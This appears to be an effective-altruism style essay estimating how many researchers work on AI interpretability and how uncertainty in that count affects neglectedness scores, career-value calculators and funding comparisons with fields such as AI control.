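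The FTE figures are not proportional to the number of papers either. Sparse coding has 44 listed outputs, or one for every 1.1 to 2.3 FTE. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) lists three outputs for 30–60 FTE, or one for every 10 to 20. Unpublished work by company staff could explain some of this difference, but the entry's ten names and FTE range also appear under "Other interpretability".

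People and papers can appear under several agendas in the review, so the sum of 384–934 probably counts some people more than once. The entries list 125 names, which belong to 102 different people. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears in five entries. If the FTE figures contain the same share of repeats, removing them lowers the range to 313–762. The true overlap could be smaller, because well-known researchers are the most likely to appear in several entries.

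Even 313 is more than twice McAleese's total. Part of the difference is because Arb Research includes data attribution and activation engineering and covers academics more fully. However, it doesn't count Transluce's work (15–30 FTE) as interpretability.

### Papers, fellowships and related academic work

Counting papers gives another estimate of direct effort. Of the 80 company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found, 19 (24%) were on interpretability. If the same share applies to the 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted for 2025, about 304 were on interpretability. At one person-year per paper, that is 304 FTE, close to the bottom of Arb Research's range with repeats removed. The low conversion rate of 0.4 person-years per paper gives 122 FTE, which happens to equal McAleese's total, and the high rate of 1.8 gives 548.

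The 24% is the weakest part of this calculation. It may be too high because companies publish interpretability research more readily than some other safety work. The conference count also leaves out company research that appears elsewhere. Adding 40 FTE for the interpretability staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would raise the total by 13%, but some of them also write conference papers.

Fellowships and volunteer programmes add less. The unpaid programmes come to about 40 FTE after allowing for dropouts and training, and one MATS summer cohort with its extensions adds about 96. If 24% of this work is on interpretability, it adds 33 FTE, or 16 if a fellow's hour is worth half of an established researcher's. Some fellows also write conference papers, so even 16 may be too many. An analyst could check the 24% by counting how many of the more than 200 MATS alumni profiled in *Where do AI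 Safety Fellows go?* joined interpretability teams.

Related academic work is the hardest part to estimate. Leech's model started from about 90,000 academics working on AI. If 3% of them study how models work or how to explain their decisions, and they spend 40% of their time on research, they contribute 1,080 FTE of research. If a tenth of that research helps people understand advanced models, it counts as 108 effective FTE.

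### The combined estimate

The table combines the three sources. An asterisk marks each number that is assumed or depends on an assumption. The low estimate uses McAleese's total as given, the middle one is based on papers, and the high one uses the top of Arb Research's range without repeats.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct researchers (FTE) | 122 | 304* | 762* |
| Fellows and volunteers (FTE) | 40* | 136* | 249* |
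| Share of their work on interpretability | 10%* | 24%* | 40%* |
| Their quality weight | 0.3* | 0.5* | 1* |
| Academics working on AI | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Share studying how models work | 1%* | 3%* | 5%* |
| Share of their time spent on research | 40%* | 40%* | 40%* |
| Relevance weight of their research | 0.02* | 0.1* | 0.5* |
| **Total effective FTE** | **130** | **428** | **1,762** |

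Direct researchers have a quality weight of 1 throughout. The totals leave out the speed-up from AI agents, because a newcomer would have the same agents as everyone else.

The highest total is almost 14 times the lowest, but it requires every input to be high at once. If the errors in the three sources are independent, a range of about 220 to 1,350 is more realistic. Changing one source at a time from its middle value shows which matters most:

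| Source | Effective FTE (low, middle, high) | Total if only this source changes |
|---|---|---|
| Related academic work | 7, 108, 900 | 327–1,220 |
| Direct researchers | 122, 304, 762 | 246–886 |
| Fellows and volunteers | 1, 16, 100 | 413–512 |

Related academic work affects the total most, mainly because its relevance weight is so uncertain. Changing that weight alone from 0.02 to 0.5 raises the total from 342 to 860. An analyst with a week to spend should ask interpretability researchers to rate the relevance of a sample of academic papers, since a census of researchers would not reduce this uncertainty. A better count of direct researchers would help almost as much, but more work on the fellowship figures would hardly change the result.

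### What the range does to the priority

Interpretability scores 7.8 for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale with the low total, 6.7 with the middle one and 5.5 with the high one. If returns are logarithmic and k is the same, one more researcher is worth 3.3 times as much at the low total, and about a quarter as much at the high total, as at the middle one. Counting only direct effort, as 80,000 Hours does, narrows the range of scores to between 6.2 and 7.8.

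Some comparisons hold despite errors of this size. AI control is research on getting useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. McAleese's list has 11 FTE in that category, which makes control about 2 points more neglected than interpretability. Arb Research estimates 5–50 FTE for control. Control is still 1.6 points more neglected when the top of that range is compared with the bottom of the range for interpretability. It could still be the lower priority if solving it would do less good or if progress is harder.

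Other comparisons depend on how an analyst classifies one organisation. McAleese's list has 100 FTE at three groups that evaluate models and 122 for interpretability, a difference of less than 0.2 points. Transluce builds tools for both purposes. Moving its 15 FTE from interpretability to evaluation would reverse the order, with 107 for interpretability and 115 for evaluation.

Averaging scores is also risky when the total is uncertain. St Jules (2020) warns in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* that logarithmic scales can lead to errors, and that the bias can grow with the uncertainty. Suppose the three totals for interpretability are equally likely. The average score then corresponds to a field of 461 people, but the expected value of one more person depends on the average of 1/E, which corresponds to a field of only 283. Using the average score would therefore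 understate that value by almost 40%. Calculating the value at each total before averaging avoids this error.

St Jules also points out that the three factors may be correlated. Someone who expects today's methods to work on future models will give academic research a high relevance weight, which raises E, and will probably expect each doubling of effort to achieve more, which raises k. A higher E lowers k/E and a higher k raises it, so two people could disagree strongly about total effort and still put a similar value on the next researcher. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* therefore recommends varying the inputs together, in combinations someone might believe, instead of one at a time.

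### A calculator that turns effort into the value of a career

Disagreements about total effort also affect estimates of how much good a career can do. In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a spreadsheet that estimates the value of becoming an AI safety researcher. It assumes that each doubling of accumulated research reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level, and that the field's total is roughly 15,000 researcher-years, adjusted for quality. One more quality-adjusted year then reduces the risk by

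−ln(0.95) ÷ ln 2 ÷ 15,000 = 0.0005% of its current level.

If the total is 30,000, the same year of work reduces the risk by half as much. A total of 15,000 researcher-years is high for today. McAleese's estimate of 1,100 FTE and a growth rate of 21% imply about 6,300 by 2025. At that rate, the total would reach 15,000 around 2029 or 2030, soon after the student expects to graduate.

The student expected to work for 3.6 years before the arrival of AGI. The spreadsheet gives a beginner a quality weight of 0.3 for the first two years and 0.7 after that, so the career comes to 1.7 quality-adjusted years. It then counts only 30% of this work, on the assumption that someone else would otherwise have done much of it. Using further assumptions about the risk and the number of lives at stake, it estimates that the career is as valuable as giving an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which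 recommends effective charities.

In May 2026 the student added a warning that the spreadsheet had wrongly attributed its 0.75% risk of catastrophe to a group of forecasters called Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. It had also cited a January 2026 forecast from the group that did not exist. The student no longer knew where the 0.75% came from, thought other figures were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The post's claim that lowering the 5% to 3% reduces the result to $1 million a year also seems wrong, because a proportional reduction would give about $3 million.

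The mistake about risk changes that input by a factor of 33, more than the entire range for interpretability. The 5% is also a guess, and the student said nobody had measured it. A better count of researchers would therefore add little to this calculation until the other inputs improve.

Using the calculator for interpretability alone would require a new value for the 5%, because that figure describes a doubling of all AI safety research. If an analyst kept the 5% but replaced 15,000 with interpretability's 406 accumulated researcher-years, one more year would appear to reduce the risk 37 times as much, only because the analyst had measured effort for interpretability and benefit for all AI safety research.

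### Returns that do not follow a logarithm

All these results assume that an extra person is worth k/E. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) questions how well that value can be estimated from a count of people. He distinguishes three meanings of "neglected": that extra resources would support more promising work, that you care about a cause more than society does, and that few people or dollars now go to it. The second and third are easier to measure, but matter only as evidence for the first. Oesterheld argues that translating them into the first is difficult because curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape.

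Returns may diminish more slowly when a problem is bigger. An analyst can express this by valuing the next person at k/(E + s), where s is roughly the number of people who can join before crowding matters much. If s is 1,000 for interpretability, raising E from 122 to 428 reduces that value by 21%, whereas k/E falls by 71%. Moving E across the whole range from 130 to 1,762 would change the value by a factor of 2.4 instead of 14. An analyst who thinks a field has plenty of good unexplored questions should therefore worry less about miscounting its staff.

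The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours should give neglectedness much less weight. One of its arguments concerns problems, such as developing a vaccine, where partial progress is worth little until the solution is complete. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, early hours contribute as much as late ones. Reverse engineering a whole model might be like this, since a partial account could miss the part that causes deception. Pragmatic interpretability is different because a detector that catches some lies is useful at once.

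Much of this objection does not hold in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, where the value of more work halves whenever accumulated effort doubles, even though all the benefit comes at the end. Crowding matters even when the amount of work needed is known, because an extra year of work saves less time in a larger field. One extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by three days if 122 people are working when it arrives, and by less than one day if 428 are.

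The essay criticizes the formula because its three ratios cancel, which Cotton-Barratt defended, and because it requires dividing by zero when nobody works on a problem. A commenter replied that the ratios work when the added effort is small compared with existing effort, as it is when one person joins interpretability research. For a problem nobody works on, an analyst can use absolute amounts instead.

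Returns can also increase for a while, because early researchers may build tools or work out which questions are worth asking, which makes later work more productive. The essay adds that people often choose their work badly, leaving good opportunities in crowded fields. Another commenter pointed out that returns still diminish for someone who chooses well. Even if everyone else chooses projects at random, more of the best ones will already be taken in a larger field.

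*Against neglectedness* is most persuasive about differences between people. A few researchers contribute far more than the rest, and someone may be much better suited to one problem than to another. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can change the comparison between two problems by up to a factor of 100, more than the 14-fold range for interpretability. Someone who is unusually good at interpretability should probably work on it even if the high total is right.

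One commenter suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, so that more money makes an extra person more useful. But with logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person still depends only on the number of people. If funding quadruples while staff numbers stay the same, an extra person adds twice as much to effective resources, but those resources have also doubled, so each added unit is worth half as much.

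### Counting effort on each solution

A crowded problem can have a good solution that hardly anyone is working on. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the people working on each solution instead of each problem. Its example is nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to prevention, but only a small fraction of that amount goes to research on how to grow food if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

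Within interpretability, Arb Research estimates that 10–30 FTE work on causal abstractions and 100–200 on reverse engineering. Counting each agenda separately makes causal abstractions look about 2 points more neglected, a difference that a single total for interpretability hides. The comparison is fair only if the analyst also estimates each agenda's benefit separately.

A small count may also reflect a judgement that the method does not work. One reply gave the example of a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that stick to a chosen target. The company has almost no competitors if you count only other aptamer companies, but many if you count everyone who sells laboratory tests. Sparse coding is another example. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with its main tool, sparse autoencoders, and gave that research lower priority. If others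 follow, the method will look more neglected because of poor results, which should discourage newcomers.

Another reply suggested choosing the level of detail to fit the decision. The best solutions can change within a few years, so someone planning a career over ten or twenty years may do better to choose a problem than a solution. The commenter also expected problems to differ in value more than solutions do, but accepted that an excellent solution to a second-tier problem could be better than an average solution to a top one. A donor funding one project this year has more reason to count the people working on that project's method.

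### Estimating the value of the next project directly

Some critics would skip the total. A donor wants to know how much good the next grant will do, and you can estimate that without counting everyone already in the field or making an assumption about diminishing returns. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* agrees that it is sometimes better to estimate what a particular project, or a sudden increase in resources, would achieve.

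For interpretability, a donor could ask what three more researchers working on lie detection would produce in a year. The answer might be a detector that catches some share of deceptive answers in a model that companies already use. The donor would then estimate how likely a company is to adopt it and how much harm it would prevent. Each step is uncertain, but the donor can check the first ones against the results of earlier projects, which nobody can do for k.

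Defenders of the three-part framework reply that, for this kind of research, it is easier to guess what doubling the number of researchers would achieve than what one grant would. A direct estimate also has to account for what other people will do. If five teams are already building lie detectors, a sixth may make a good one available only a few weeks sooner. Estimating that effect means counting the people working on lie detectors, but not everyone in interpretability.

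The guide recommends checking estimates against others of a very different kind. If the direct estimate for a lie-detection project is ten times the value that k/E gives for the same amount of work, the project may be unusually good, or one of the estimates may be wrong. A donor who finds such a gap should look for its cause before relying on either figure.
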